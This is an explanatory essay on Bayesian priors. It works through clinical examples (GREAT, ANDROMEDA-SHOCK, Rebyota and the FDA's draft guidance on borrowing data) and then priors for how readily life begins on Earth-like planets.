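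A Cochrane review, *Pre-hospital versus in-hospital thrombolysis for ST-elevation myocardial infarction* (2014), included only three trials with a total of 538 patients, apparently without GREAT or EMIP. It found 27% fewer deaths with earlier treatment, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 63% fewer to 41% more. That range includes both GREAT's estimate and the posterior, so these trials do not show which estimate was better.

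Some evidence also favours GREAT's larger figure. After a year, the odds ratio among its patients was 0.42, and after five years those treated at home had still survived longer on average. But these are the same patients, so if chance had put more of the sicker ones in the hospital group, the difference could have lasted for years. In another of the six trials, in which paramedics gave the drug, the odds ratio after a year was 1.14, slightly in favour of hospital treatment. Morrison and colleagues' pooled estimate for one year was 0.68, with an interval from 0.26 to 1.80, which is too wide to be informative.

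### A septic shock trial with a less decisive prior

The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial compared two ways of guiding treatment of septic shock, in which an infection causes a dangerous failure of the circulation. Doctors either measured lactate in the blood or pressed on the skin and timed how quickly its colour returned. According to JournalFeed's *ANDROMEDA-SHOCK*, a summary for clinicians, 34.9% of patients died when doctors used the skin test and 43.4% when they used lactate.

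The difference in deaths within 28 days had a P value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time. *Effects of a Resuscitation Strategy Targeting Peripheral Perfusion Status versus Serum Lactate* (Zampieri and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the trial with Bayesian methods. According to JournalFeed, the skin test had a more than 90% chance of being better even under the most pessimistic assumptions.

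A rough calculation shows why the probability was so high. The two death rates correspond to an odds ratio of 0.70, and a P value of 0.06 implies a standard error of about 0.19 on the log scale, half of GREAT's. With a flat prior, the probability of benefit is 97%. A prior centred on no effect and carrying as much weight as the trial halves the estimated effect on the log scale, moving the odds ratio to 0.84, but lowers the probability of benefit only to 91%.

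A firmer sceptic, with a prior as precise as the GREAT cardiologist's but centred on no effect, would put the probability of benefit at about 86% and the odds ratio at 0.89. So whether the result survives pessimistic assumptions depends on how pessimistic they are. A 90% probability of benefit also leaves a 10% probability of no benefit or harm, and the 90% includes benefits smaller than the one seen in the trial.

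In *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026), Gelman objects to treating the probability of benefit as the main question. He argues that effects vary between patients and over time, so it is more useful to ask how large the average effect is than whether it is above zero.

### Why striking results from small trials tend to shrink

GREAT is only one trial, and people retell its story partly because its result looked too good. But we have a general reason to expect striking results from small trials to be exaggerated.

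Suppose the true odds ratio was 0.83, as Morrison and colleagues estimated, and that doctors had run many trials as small as GREAT. To reach the usual standard of statistical significance in favour of home treatment, a trial would need an observed odds ratio below 0.49. Only about 7% of the trials would meet this standard, and all of those would greatly overstate the benefit. Their average odds ratio would be about 0.42, a 58% cut in the odds of death when the true cut was 17%. If journals and newspapers pay more attention to significant results, readers will mostly hear about trials in which chance exaggerated the benefit.

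Some statistically significant results will come from treatments that don't work. Spiegelhalter cites a calculation that Simon published in 1994, which has the same form as the blood-test example. If 20 of 200 trials test an effective treatment, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect 16 true discoveries and 9 false ones. So 36% of the apparent discoveries would be wrong. The prior here is the 10% of treatments that work, which Spiegelhalter considers a reasonable estimate.

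A prior built from past trials can correct for exaggeration as well as for false alarms. Van Zwet and colleagues have derived priors of this type from trials in the Cochrane database, a large collection of systematic reviews of medical research. Such a prior can describe the signal-to-noise ratio, which is a trial's true effect divided by its standard error. Nobody observes this ratio directly. What we observe is the estimated effect divided by the standard error, which equals the true ratio plus random noise with a variance of 1. If the noise is independent of the true ratio, the variances add:

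variance of observed ratios = variance of true ratios + 1

We can therefore estimate the variance of the true ratios by subtracting 1 from the variance of the observed ones. Suppose the observed ratios in a large collection of trials average zero and have a variance of 2. The true ratios would then have a variance of 1, so half the observed variation would be noise. If the true ratios follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true ratio for a new trial from the same population is half its observed ratio. Statisticians use the term shrinkage for this pull towards the centre of the prior. This much shrinkage would move GREAT's odds ratio from 0.48 to 0.69, without using any knowledge of heart attacks.

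The figure of 2 is only an illustration, and a single bell curve may be too simple. If most treatments do little but a few have very large effects, a bell curve would shrink their estimates too much for those few. A prior with a tall centre and long tails can shrink modest results heavily while barely changing overwhelming ones.

Gelman, who works with van Zwet, recommends a sceptical prior centred on zero as the default for clinical trials. He distinguishes it from a prior centred on harm, with which it takes especially strong evidence to conclude that a treatment helps. He also warns against centring a prior on a noisy past estimate. This may have been a small problem for GREAT, because the middle of the cardiologist's prior, at 0.77, was more optimistic than the 0.83 that Morrison and colleagues found. If the early trials that informed this prior had exaggerated the benefit, the prior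 would have exaggerated it too.

### When past trials are a poor guide

The obvious objection to all such priors is that the new trial may differ from the earlier ones. The drug may work in a way that no earlier drug did, or the patients may be sicker. Shrinking the result towards the average of past trials would then hide a real advance.

Many of GREAT's patients lived in towns and villages far from the hospital in Aberdeen, so treating them at home saved a median of 130 minutes. In EMIP, treating patients before they reached hospital saved 55 minutes. If the drug's benefit depends on how early it is given, GREAT's patients should have gained more than EMIP's, and a prior based on other trials would have been too pessimistic for them.

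Morrison and colleagues cite Boersma and colleagues' analysis of eight trials, in which treating patients about an hour earlier saved 21 lives per 1,000. If the benefit is proportional to the time saved, treating them 130 minutes earlier would save about 45 per 1,000. That would have lowered the death rate in GREAT by 29%, from 15.5% to about 11%. The extra time could therefore explain a somewhat larger benefit than the posterior's 24%, but not the 49% observed in the trial.

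Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026), in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, recommend building this kind of adjustment into the prior. They treat the effect in each trial as a random draw from a population of possible effects, and would ideally include features of the trials that explain why some effects are larger. For heart attacks, one such feature would be the time saved. The prior would then predict a larger benefit for a trial in remote villages than for one in a city. This only works for differences that someone has thought of and measured, and six trials provide little data for estimating how the effect varies with them.

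But a prior doesn't have to be exactly right to improve an estimate. Using the cardiologist's prior adds some bias but removes most of the trial's random error. For a trial of GREAT's size, combining the data with that prior would give a smaller squared error on average than using the data alone if the true odds ratio was anywhere between about 0.52 and 1.16. That range runs from a treatment that nearly halves the odds of death to one that does slight harm.

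If the true odds ratio is outside the range, the prior makes the estimate worse. For example, if the true odds ratio for home treatment were 0.48, the cardiologist's estimates would average 0.73 over repeated trials of this size. The credible interval after a typical trial would run from 0.58 to 0.93, which excludes the true value. A larger trial would eventually correct the mistake, but a health service that relied on the smaller one might decide that home treatment wasn't worth paying for.

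## A drug trial decided with the help of an earlier trial

Rebyota is an enema made from donated human stool. It is meant to stop *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe and sometimes fatal diarrhoea, from returning after a course of antibiotics. Antibiotics clear the infection but damage the gut's normal bacteria, which makes it easier for *C. difficile* to grow back. The donated stool replaces those normal bacteria.

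In Rebyota's main trial, 71.2% of the patients who received it stayed free of the infection for eight weeks, compared with 62.4% on placebo. That result alone would have fallen short of the usual standard of evidence. Its developer, Rebiotix, combined the result with data from an earlier, smaller trial, and together they met the standard. The FDA approved the treatment in 2022.

The cardiologist's prior in GREAT carried about eight times as much information as the trial's data. The prior for Rebyota came from patients' results rather than an expert's opinion, and it carried less than a third as much information as the new data. It still decided whether the trial succeeded, because the new data alone fell just short of the threshold.

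### Why the company borrowed data

Rebiotix planned two phase 3 trials, the large trials run to confirm that a treatment works, with about 300 patients in each. It ran only one because it struggled to recruit patients (FDA, 2022). In 2013 the FDA had decided not to enforce its usual rules against doctors who gave unapproved stool transplants to patients whose *C. difficile* had not responded to standard treatment, so patients could get a transplant without risking a placebo. The FDA agreed to accept a single phase 3 trial that borrowed data from an earlier phase 2 trial, which had compared doses.

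In the phase 2 trial, investigators had randomly assigned 133 patients to two doses of Rebyota, two doses of placebo, or one of each. Neither Rebyota group did significantly better than the placebo group. The company borrowed results from only the placebo and one-dose groups, because patients in phase 3 would get one dose. Leaving out the two-dose group probably mattered little, since treatment succeeded in 25 patients in each Rebyota group.

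The phase 3 trial ran from 2017 to 2020 and assigned two patients to Rebyota for every one on placebo. The main analysis covered 262 patients and left out those who did not complete the treatment or who quit early for unrelated reasons. Treatment succeeded in 126 of 177 patients on Rebyota and 53 of 85 on placebo.

To combine the trials, the company used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which assumes that the true success rates differ from trial to trial but come from a common distribution. The closer the observed results are, the less variation the model estimates between trials and the more weight it gives the old one. *Efficacy and Safety of RBX2660 in PUNCH CD3* (Khanna, Assi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company added the model to its statistical plan after recruitment had begun but before anyone unblinded the results. The company already knew the phase 2 results by then.

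### What the borrowing changed

A rough calculation shows that phase 3 would have fallen short without the earlier trial. The benefit in phase 3 was 8.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.3 points (the square root of 0.712 × 0.288 / 177 + 0.624 × 0.376 / 85). The benefit is therefore 1.4 standard errors above zero. With a flat prior, the probability that Rebyota does any good is then 92%, below the 97.5% the trial needed.

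In the phase 2 data that the FDA eventually used, treatment succeeded in 25 of 39 patients on one dose and 19 of 43 on placebo, a benefit of 19.9 percentage points with a standard error of 10.8. Weighting each trial's benefit by its precision and averaging, as in the heart-attack example, gives a benefit of 11.6 points and a 98.4% probability that the drug is better than placebo. Pooling the patients as if they had all been in one trial gives 13.7 points and 99.4%. The table compares these figures with the company's results.

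| Analysis | Success on Rebyota | Success on placebo | Benefit, in points | Probability of any benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 alone | 71.2% | 62.4% | 8.8 | 92% |
| Average of the two benefits | – | – | 11.6 | 98.4% |
| Company's first analysis | 70.4% | 58.1% | 12.3 | 98.6% |
| Realigned analysis | 70.6% | 57.5% | 13.1 | 99.1% |
| All patients pooled | 69.9% | 56.3% | 13.7 | 99.4% |

Simple pooling exaggerates the benefit. Patients in phase 2 did worse than patients in phase 3 whether they received Rebyota or placebo, and they make up 34% of the pooled placebo group but only 18% of the pooled Rebyota group. Part of the 13.7 points therefore reflects a difference between the trials rather than the treatment's effect.

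The company's model gave results between the average and the simple pooling. It barely changed the estimated success rate on Rebyota, but it lowered the rate on placebo from the observed 62.4% to 57.5%. In effect, it attributed some of the phase 3 placebo patients' success to chance. That adjustment produced nearly all of the increase in the estimated benefit, from 8.8 to 13.1 points.

The FDA and the company had set two thresholds. A probability of benefit above 97.503% would count as one successful trial, and a probability above 99.933% could count as two. Without borrowing, these thresholds correspond to type I error rates of 2.5% and 0.125%, adjusted for two interim analyses at which the trial could have stopped early. Rebyota met only the first threshold.

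In *FDA Review of Effectiveness and Safety*, Adewuni and Gao (2022) also gave a 93% probability that the benefit exceeded 5 percentage points and a 71.5% probability that it exceeded 10. They reported that, in the phase 3 data alone, 65.5% of patients on Rebyota and 56.5% on placebo were still free of the infection after six months, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.156).

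### Whether the two trials were similar enough

Borrowing makes sense only if the old trial is informative about the new one. Both Rebyota trials were randomised and blinded, and they tested the same product in patients with recurrent infections. The FDA judged them "generally exchangeable" but not identical, so it wanted a model that would borrow less if their results disagreed.

In its 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials, the FDA calls results exchangeable if someone who saw the values without their labels would have no basis for matching them. By this test, the benefits of Rebyota in the two trials were plausibly exchangeable, since nobody had a strong reason to expect a larger benefit in one than in the other. The success rates on placebo were less exchangeable. Patients generally needed at least two recurrences to enter phase 2 but only one to enter phase 3, and each recurrence makes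 another more likely. Anyone who knew this would have guessed that the lower placebo rate came from phase 2.

The placebo rate was much higher in phase 3 (62%) than in phase 2 (44%). Khanna and colleagues suggest two reasons. About a third of the phase 3 patients had had only one recurrence, and some may not have had an active infection, because the most common diagnostic test can give false positives. The second reason would not explain the difference very well, since most patients in both trials had the same test.

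The FDA's subgroup figures cast some doubt on the first reason too. Among phase 3 patients who had had at least three episodes of infection, as phase 2 generally required, the placebo success rate was 63.5%, about the same as the 60.6% among patients with fewer episodes and far above the phase 2 rate. The benefit of Rebyota in these more comparable patients was only 4.3 points. But the groups are small, and the results change if the patients are divided at more than three episodes instead. The group with more episodes then has a placebo rate of 53.6% and a benefit of 16.1 points. We therefore can't tell from the subgroups why the placebo rates differed between the trials.

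A formal check for prior-data conflict asks how surprising the new data are under the prior. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a paper about software for documenting priors, gives a standard version for bell curves:

z = (new estimate − prior mean) / √(prior variance + variance of new estimate)

The z-value for Rebyota's benefit is (8.8 − 19.9) / √(10.8² + 6.3²), or about −0.9. A gap at least this large would arise by chance 37% of the time, so there is no sign of conflict. The z-value for the placebo success rates is about 2.0, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 5% of the time. The trials therefore disagreed most clearly in their placebo groups, where borrowing also changed the estimate most.

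Failing to find a conflict is weak evidence that there isn't one. The check would have reached the usual 5% level only if the benefits in these two trials had differed by at least about 24 points. Penn recommends treating the result as a matter of degree, because such checks usually lack the power to give a yes-or-no answer.

Another reason to be wary of borrowing from phase 2 is that companies usually go on to phase 3 only if the phase 2 results look promising. Those results are therefore likely to exaggerate the benefit, as striking results from small trials tend to. Rebyota's estimated benefit fell from 19.9 points in phase 2 to 8.8 in phase 3. Chance could easily explain the fall, but we would also expect a fall if the phase 2 result had been exaggerated.

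The two trials also differed in which patients the analysis counted. During its review, the FDA asked the company to apply the phase 3 definitions to the phase 2 data. This removed three patients on Rebyota and one on placebo, none of whom had counted as successes, and raised the phase 2 benefit from 16.3 to 19.9 points. The probability of benefit rose from 98.6% to 99.1% in the main analysis and fell from 98.7% to 98.6% in a second analysis that included nearly all treated patients.

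The FDA requested this change when the results of both trials were already known, which is usually a bad time to alter a prior. Its draft guidance recommends using the same definitions in both trials where possible, but warns that reanalysing an old trial can introduce bias by fitting the analysis to a result that was high by chance. For Rebyota, the change did not affect the conclusion, because every version of the analysis met the lower threshold but not the higher one.

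### How to limit the influence of borrowed data

The draft guidance uses trials in children to show why a regulator might want to limit borrowing. If a drug has already succeeded in large trials in adults, a prior that uses the adult results at full strength may meet the standard for success before any child has enrolled. The data from children could then make little difference. The FDA suggests centring the prior on a benefit similar to that seen in adults but making it wider, in case children respond differently.

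The regulator can use effective sample size to measure how much a prior contributes. The published credible interval for Rebyota's benefit runs from 2.3 to 24.0 points, which is narrower than phase 3 alone would give. Without borrowing, an interval this narrow would have required roughly 70 more phase 3 patients, so the model used most of the information from the 82 borrowed patients. Averaging the two trials' benefits without discounting phase 2 would have added as much information as about 88 phase 3 patients. This exceeds the number borrowed because phase 2 had equal-sized groups, which makes each patient slightly more informative about the difference between the groups. The guidance notes that effective sample size can exceed the old study's actual size for other reasons, such as greater variability among the new patients.

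The simplest way to reduce the influence of old data is a power prior, which raises the old trial's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. If that likelihood is a bell curve, this multiplies its precision by the power and leaves its centre unchanged. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the effective sample size as approximately the power times the number of old patients, so at a power of 0.5 the 82 patients from phase 2 would count as about 41.

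The table applies different powers to the Rebyota data. One column borrows only the phase 2 benefit, and the other borrows the success rate in each group.

| Weight given to phase 2 patients | Probability of benefit, borrowing the benefit only | Probability of benefit, borrowing both success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 25% | 94.7% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| 75% | 97.6% | 98.9% |
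| 100% | 98.4% | 99.4% |

The trial meets the 97.5% threshold only if each phase 2 patient counts for at least 72% of a phase 3 patient in the first version, or 43% in the second. Someone who counted each phase 2 patient as 25% of a phase 3 patient would conclude that the trial had narrowly failed.

With a power prior, the analyst chooses in advance how much to discount the earlier trial, and the discount stays the same whatever the new data look like. Hierarchical models and mixture priors borrow more when the old and new data agree better. In a hierarchical model, the amount of borrowing depends largely on the prior for how much the true results vary between trials, so Chen and colleagues advise paying the most attention to that prior. The choice matters especially with only two trials, which provide very little information about this variation. In the version that borrows only the benefit,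 Rebyota would have missed the threshold if the true benefit varied between trials with a standard deviation of more than about 5 points.

A mixture prior combines two priors, one based on the old trial and one that is vague. The analyst gives the first a weight, which the FDA interprets as the probability that the old data apply to the new trial. When the new data arrive, Bayes' theorem updates this weight according to how well each prior predicted them.

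Suppose we give a weight of 50% to the phase 2 prior and 50% to a vague prior centred on no benefit, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) calculate this standard deviation in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* for the difference between two success rates that each have a flat prior. The phase 3 result raises the weight on the phase 2 prior to 70%, and the probability of benefit is 96.4%, just short of the threshold. If patients on Rebyota had done 10 points worse than those on placebo, the weight would have fallen to 16%.

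If the groups had done equally well, however, the weight would have fallen only to 48%. The phase 2 estimate is so uncertain that finding no benefit in phase 3 would be only weak evidence against it. Basing the amount of borrowing on how closely the trials' results agree protects well against an obvious conflict, but much less well against a useless drug that looked promising in a small trial.

Because there are several defensible ways to discount old data, the FDA also wants a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the analysis with other reasonable priors to see how far the conclusion moves. The table above does this for one kind of prior. Power-scaling, which Kallioinen and colleagues published in 2023, checks sensitivity without requiring anyone to think of alternative priors. It raises the prior, and separately the likelihood, to a power slightly above or below 1 and measures how the posterior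 changes. If changing the prior moves the posterior but changing the likelihood hardly does, the prior is dominating the data. If both changes move the posterior, the prior and the data may be in conflict.

With the phase 2 benefit as the prior, raising the prior to the power 0.8 gives an estimate of 11.2 points, and raising it to the power 1.25 gives 12.1. Doing the same to the phase 3 data gives the same two estimates in the opposite order. These changes are small compared with the standard error of about 5 points. Modest changes in the prior therefore have little effect on the estimated benefit, but they can change the verdict because the result is close to the threshold.

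### Why borrowing raises the type I error rate

A prior that favours a benefit makes it easier for a drug to pass, whether or not it works. Without borrowing, Rebyota would have needed an observed benefit of about 12.3 points in phase 3. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a result that good 2.5% of the time. With the phase 2 benefit included at full strength, 7.5 points would have been enough, which would happen by chance about 12% of the time. The figure is about 6% at half strength and about the same with the mixture prior. Once the company borrowed data, the 2.5% behind Rebyota's lower threshold was therefore not the trial's actual type I error rate.

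Borrowing also helps effective drugs pass. If Rebyota's true benefit were 13 points, including the phase 2 result at full strength would raise its chance of passing from about 55% to 81%. But this gain and the higher error rate both come from lowering the benefit required in phase 3 from 12.3 points to 7.5. If the FDA had insisted on a 2.5% error rate given the phase 2 result, the company would have had to raise the required probability until the drug again needed a 12.3-point benefit in phase 3, and the borrowed data would then have had no effect on the verdict.

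People disagree about whether the higher type I error rate is a problem. For a frequentist, limiting it protects patients whatever anyone believes about the drug. The FDA argues in its draft guidance that this rate is a poor measure of how much a trial borrows, and that it is inconsistent to adopt a prior that assumes some benefit and then judge that prior by what would happen if the drug had none. The FDA also points out that methods like mixture priors borrow less when the new result is close to zero.

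The point about mixture priors is only partly convincing for a trial like Rebyota's. After a result of exactly zero, the mixture prior would still have given phase 2 a weight of 48%, instead of 70%, and the type I error rate would still have been about 6%. The charge of inconsistency is stronger, but only if the old data are relevant. Anyone who doubts this has good reason to ask how often the method would lead to a useless drug being approved.

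A Bayesian might prefer to ask how many of the drugs that pass are useless. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues, 2026) answers this with the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The Bayes factor for a pass is the probability that an effective drug passes divided by the probability that a useless one does.

Suppose Rebyota either adds 13 points or does nothing, and a reviewer considers these equally likely and ignores phase 2. With full borrowing, a pass multiplies the odds that the drug works by about 81/12, or 7, which leaves a one in eight chance that it is useless. A second reviewer accepts the phase 2 data, which are about 4.5 times as probable if the drug works as if it does nothing. After a pass, this reviewer's odds that the drug works are about 31 to 1, which leaves about a 3% chance that it is useless.

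The two reviewers agree about the trial's design but disagree about its error rate. Massonnaud and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee a limit on this kind of error, because it depends on whose prior is used. A regulator can, however, limit the type I error rate without settling that disagreement. Massonnaud and colleagues also find that repeated interim analyses make a successful result less informative, even when everyone shares the same prior.

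### What the FDA's draft guidance asks for

The FDA gives Rebyota as its first example of Bayesian methods in drug trials. In draft guidance published in January 2026, it asks companies to justify the prior and specify it in full in the trial's protocol. A company that wants to borrow data has to explain why the data are relevant and say whether it could run the trial without them.

The justification must cover all the relevant evidence, including any that suggests the drug doesn't work. The company should set the rules for including studies before it searches for them, describe any source it left out and say why, and show that it did not pick the most favourable results. The FDA adds that choosing the borrowing method before seeing the earlier trials' results can help. This was no longer possible for Rebyota, because the phase 2 trial had finished before the company decided to borrow from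 it.

Companies should also measure the prior's influence. The FDA wants to see the effective sample size across the whole plausible range of results, because under a mixture prior or a hierarchical model it depends on the trial's results. Before the trial, the company should simulate what would happen if the new data conflicted with the prior, including if the drug had no effect. Afterwards, it should report how much the data conflicted with the prior and give the results under priors that borrow more or less. Readers could then see whether the conclusion depended on the borrowing, as it did for Rebyota.

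The draft requires control of the type I error rate only in some designs. The FDA considers it appropriate when a company uses Bayesian methods mainly to run a complicated adaptive trial, or uses a prior meant to contain no outside information. Pfizer's vaccine trial, with its weak prior and 2.5% limit, followed a similar approach. When a trial borrows data, the FDA is willing to interpret the posterior probability directly. If the probability that a drug works is 98%, the regulator can ask whether a 2% chance that it doesn't is acceptable, which might depend on how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

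This approach makes the quality of the prior much more important. Rebyota's 99.1% means a 0.9% chance of no benefit only if the model borrowed the right amount, and the rough calculations above give probabilities of benefit from 92% to 99.4% depending on how much is borrowed. In 2026 people argued over whether letting companies propose their own priors threatens objectivity. Under the draft, a company proposes the prior, but it should discuss it with the FDA early and reach agreement before the trial starts.

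The FDA asked for comments by 13 March 2026 so that it could consider them before starting work on a final version. Penn still described the guidance as a draft in October 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, and companies could use another approach that satisfied the law.

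## How readily life begins, judged from one planet

The drug trials had dozens or thousands of patients, but we have only one planet from which to judge how readily life begins. The Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago. Its oldest undisputed fossils are nearly 3.5 billion years old, and some disputed chemical traces of life are 4.1 billion years old. Life's early appearance suggests, but does not establish, that it starts easily wherever conditions allow.

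However, evolution then took roughly 4 billion years to produce people who could ask how readily life begins. If it usually takes that long, a planet of the Earth's age where life started late would have nobody to ask yet. Anyone who did ask would find that life had started early on their own planet, even if it hardly ever starts at all.

### A model with one unknown rate

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, build this selection effect into a Bayesian model. They treat abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, as a random event with a constant but unknown rate, λ. This rate is the expected number of times life begins per billion years on a planet like the early Earth. The probability that life begins at least once in t billion years is then 1 − e^(−λt). The model reduces a long chain of chemistry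 to a single event, which Spiegel and Turner defend by arguing that nobody yet knows enough to justify a more detailed model.

The model needs two times, both counted from when the Earth became habitable. Life had begun by t₁, the date of its earliest trace. It had to begin by t₂, the latest start that would have left enough time for people to evolve by now. The likelihood is the probability that life begins by t₁, given that it begins by t₂:

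likelihood = (1 − e^(−λt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λt₂))

Dividing by the second probability corrects for the selection effect, because it restricts the comparison to planets where somebody could be asking.

### The most the data can do

Suppose life began within 0.3 billion years and had to begin within 1.4 billion. If the rate is very high, life is almost certain to begin within 0.3 billion years, so the likelihood is close to 1. If the rate is very low, life rarely begins before the deadline, but when it does, it is equally likely to begin at any time up to then, so the likelihood is 0.3/1.4, or about 21%. The data therefore favour a very fast rate over a very slow one by at most 1.4/0.3, or about 4.7 to 1.

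Someone who starts with even odds would end up 82% sure of the fast rate. Someone who starts at 1,000 to 1 against it would still be at more than 200 to 1 against. In the vaccine trial, people with different priors could have waited for more cases to bring their views closer together, but the Earth's early history happened only once.

The likelihood is also almost the same for all very slow rates. Whether life begins once per galaxy or once in the observable universe, the probability that it began early on a planet with observers is about 21%. The data therefore barely change the relative probabilities that the prior gave these rates.

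The size of the cap depends on uncertain dates. Spiegel and Turner's most cautious versions assume that life took up to 0.8 billion years to appear and had to appear within 0.9 billion, which gives a cap of 1.1 to 1. Their optimistic version assumes 0.2 billion years out of a possible 3 billion, which gives 15 to 1. To reach 300 to 1, they had to assume that life began within 10 million years, for which they knew of no direct evidence.

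### Whether our own existence counts as evidence

The cap exists because the model assumes that life began here in time for us to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter defended this kind of reasoning in 1983. He argued that we could only find ourselves on a planet with life, so the presence of life here is no evidence of how easily it starts.

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, objects that this reasoning would make all old evidence worthless. Three heads in a row are evidence that a coin is biased, even after we know for certain that they occurred. The evidence depends on how probable the result was beforehand, and life on Earth was much less probable beforehand if life is hard to start. Whitmire also argues that the typical waiting time for life depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star, so the two are unlikely to be similar. Life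 was almost certain to begin here if the wait is usually much shorter than the habitable period, but Whitmire puts the chance below one in ten if it is usually much longer. This gives a Bayes factor above 10 in favour of an easy start, which turns even prior odds into a probability above 91%.

The coin analogy is incomplete because the person tossing the coin would have been there to see tails. If thousands of people each tossed a fair coin three times, and only those who got three heads could report the result, every report would be of three heads and none would be evidence of a biased coin.

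Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, treat our existence as only weak evidence of how readily life begins. Their likelihood includes the probability that life begins on at least one habitable planet anywhere. With a million such planets, each habitable for 10 billion years, even a rate of one in ten million per planet per billion years would give a 63% chance of life somewhere. Our existence is therefore strong evidence only against rates so low that life would probably begin nowhere.

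Brewer and colleagues contrast this with an approach that the statistician Radford Neal proposed in 2006, in which the likelihood is the probability that somebody with exactly your memories exists. The more life there is, the higher that probability. Starting from a prior that is flat in the logarithm, you would become 99.9% sure that life begins on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, without looking at any fossils. They consider this conclusion inappropriate. So two people with the same prior could still disagree about life elsewhere because they disagree about the likelihood.

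### Why no flat prior is neutral

With such weak data, it would help to have a prior that favours no answer. The traditional way to find one is Laplace's, now called the principle of indifference. It works well for the six faces of a die, but for a quantity that can take any value in a range, the resulting prior depends on the scale used, as Fisher objected in the case of proportions.

The average waiting time for life to begin, 1/λ, is at least as natural a measure as the rate λ. The table gives the probability that the rate is below 1 per billion years under several flat priors, before and after accounting for the fact that life began within 0.3 billion years out of a possible 1.4 billion.

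| Flat prior | Range of rates, per billion years | Before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rate | 0.001 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| In the logarithm of the rate | 0.001 to 1,000 | 50% | 21% |
| In the logarithm of the rate | 10⁻¹¹ to 1,000 | 79% | 48% |
| In the logarithm of the rate | 10⁻²² to 1,000 | 88% | 64% |
| In the waiting time | 0.001 to 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

A prior that is flat in the rate gives a tiny probability to rates below 1 per billion years, because they make up only a thousandth of the range. A prior that is flat in the waiting time gives those same rates almost all the probability, because they correspond to waits of 1 to 1,000 billion years, which is almost the whole range. The data hardly change the answer under either prior.

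Spiegel and Turner prefer the logarithmic prior because it gives every order of magnitude equal weight, and we don't know even the order of magnitude of the rate. They report a 12% probability that the rate is below 1, using their optimistic dates and the narrowest range (a direct calculation from their inputs gives about 9%). But the logarithmic prior needs a lower limit. The limits of 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻²² correspond roughly to life beginning once in our galaxy and once in the observable universe. Moving the limit from 0.001 to 10⁻²² triples the final probability in the table, and we have no observation that determines where the limit should be.

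A flat prior can also go unnoticed. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded from life's early start that the chance of life arising within a billion years on an Earth-like planet was above 13%, with 95% confidence. Spiegel and Turner point out that their method implicitly used a flat prior on that chance, which gives an 87% probability to values above 13% before anyone looks at the Earth. Brewer (2008) had also reanalysed the problem, in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, and found that the early start is some evidence that life is common, but does not rule out that life began only once in the history of the universe.

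### Attempts to repair the principle of indifference

Several statisticians have looked for rules that would give everyone the same prior. Harold Jeffreys made the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply an experiment would distinguish each value of the unknown quantity from nearby values. This removes the dependence on scale, because the Fisher information changes in exactly the way needed to keep the priors consistent when someone switches from rates to waiting times.

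However, the prior now depends on which experiment we imagine. If we time how long life takes to begin, the rule gives the logarithmic prior, which again needs arbitrary limits. If we record only whether life begins before a planet becomes uninhabitable, the rule gives a different prior, which the astronomer David Kipping adopted in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020). Kipping considers f, the fraction of times life would begin if we could rerun the Earth's history many times. The Jeffreys prior for f is proportional to 1/√(f(1 − f)), which is highest near 0 and 1. It needs no arbitrary limits, and it gives equal probability to values of f above and below one half.

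Kipping's prior is still informative about how rare life might be. If the Earth stays habitable for 5.3 billion years, as Kipping assumes, the prior gives a 96% probability to rates below 1 per billion years, but only about a 1 in 200,000 chance to rates below 10⁻¹¹, the level at which life would begin about once per galaxy. The widest logarithmic prior in the table gives those rates a 44% chance. Someone who thinks the origin of life may have required an extremely unlikely chemical accident would not accept Kipping's prior as a description of ignorance.

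Kipping also considered a more extreme version, the Haldane prior, which is proportional to 1/(f(1 − f)). The physicist E. T. Jaynes had argued for it as the least informative choice. It reflects the idea that life probably begins on almost all suitable planets or almost none, since it would be a coincidence if the laws of nature made it begin on about half. But its total probability is infinite, and the Earth's data are too weak to make the posterior's total finite, so the posterior isn't usable.

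Reference priors, which José Bernardo introduced in 1979, maximise the information an analyst can expect to gain from the data. With one unknown quantity, they usually agree with Jeffreys's rule. They often work better than that rule when there are several, but the analyst has to say which quantity matters most, and that choice can change the prior.

Jaynes also advocated maximum entropy, which picks the most spread-out distribution that fits some stated facts, such as a known average. This avoids adding assumptions beyond those facts, but someone has to choose the facts and the scale on which to measure the spread. If we know only that the rate lies between 0.001 and 1,000, the method gives a flat prior on whichever scale we picked, so it doesn't solve the problem of choosing a scale.

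Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue in *The prior can generally only be understood* that the usual default priors depend on assumptions about the likelihood, and that many also rely on approximations that hold only when the data are plentiful. They give the example of a survey in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A flat prior on the difference amounts to a strong claim that enormous differences are plausible, even though it looks cautious. It gives a 99% probability that attractive parents have more daughters, and an even chance that the true gap exceeds 8 points. Known differences in the sex ratio between large groups are usually half a point or less. With a prior that reflects this, the estimated gap falls to less than a hundredth of a point.

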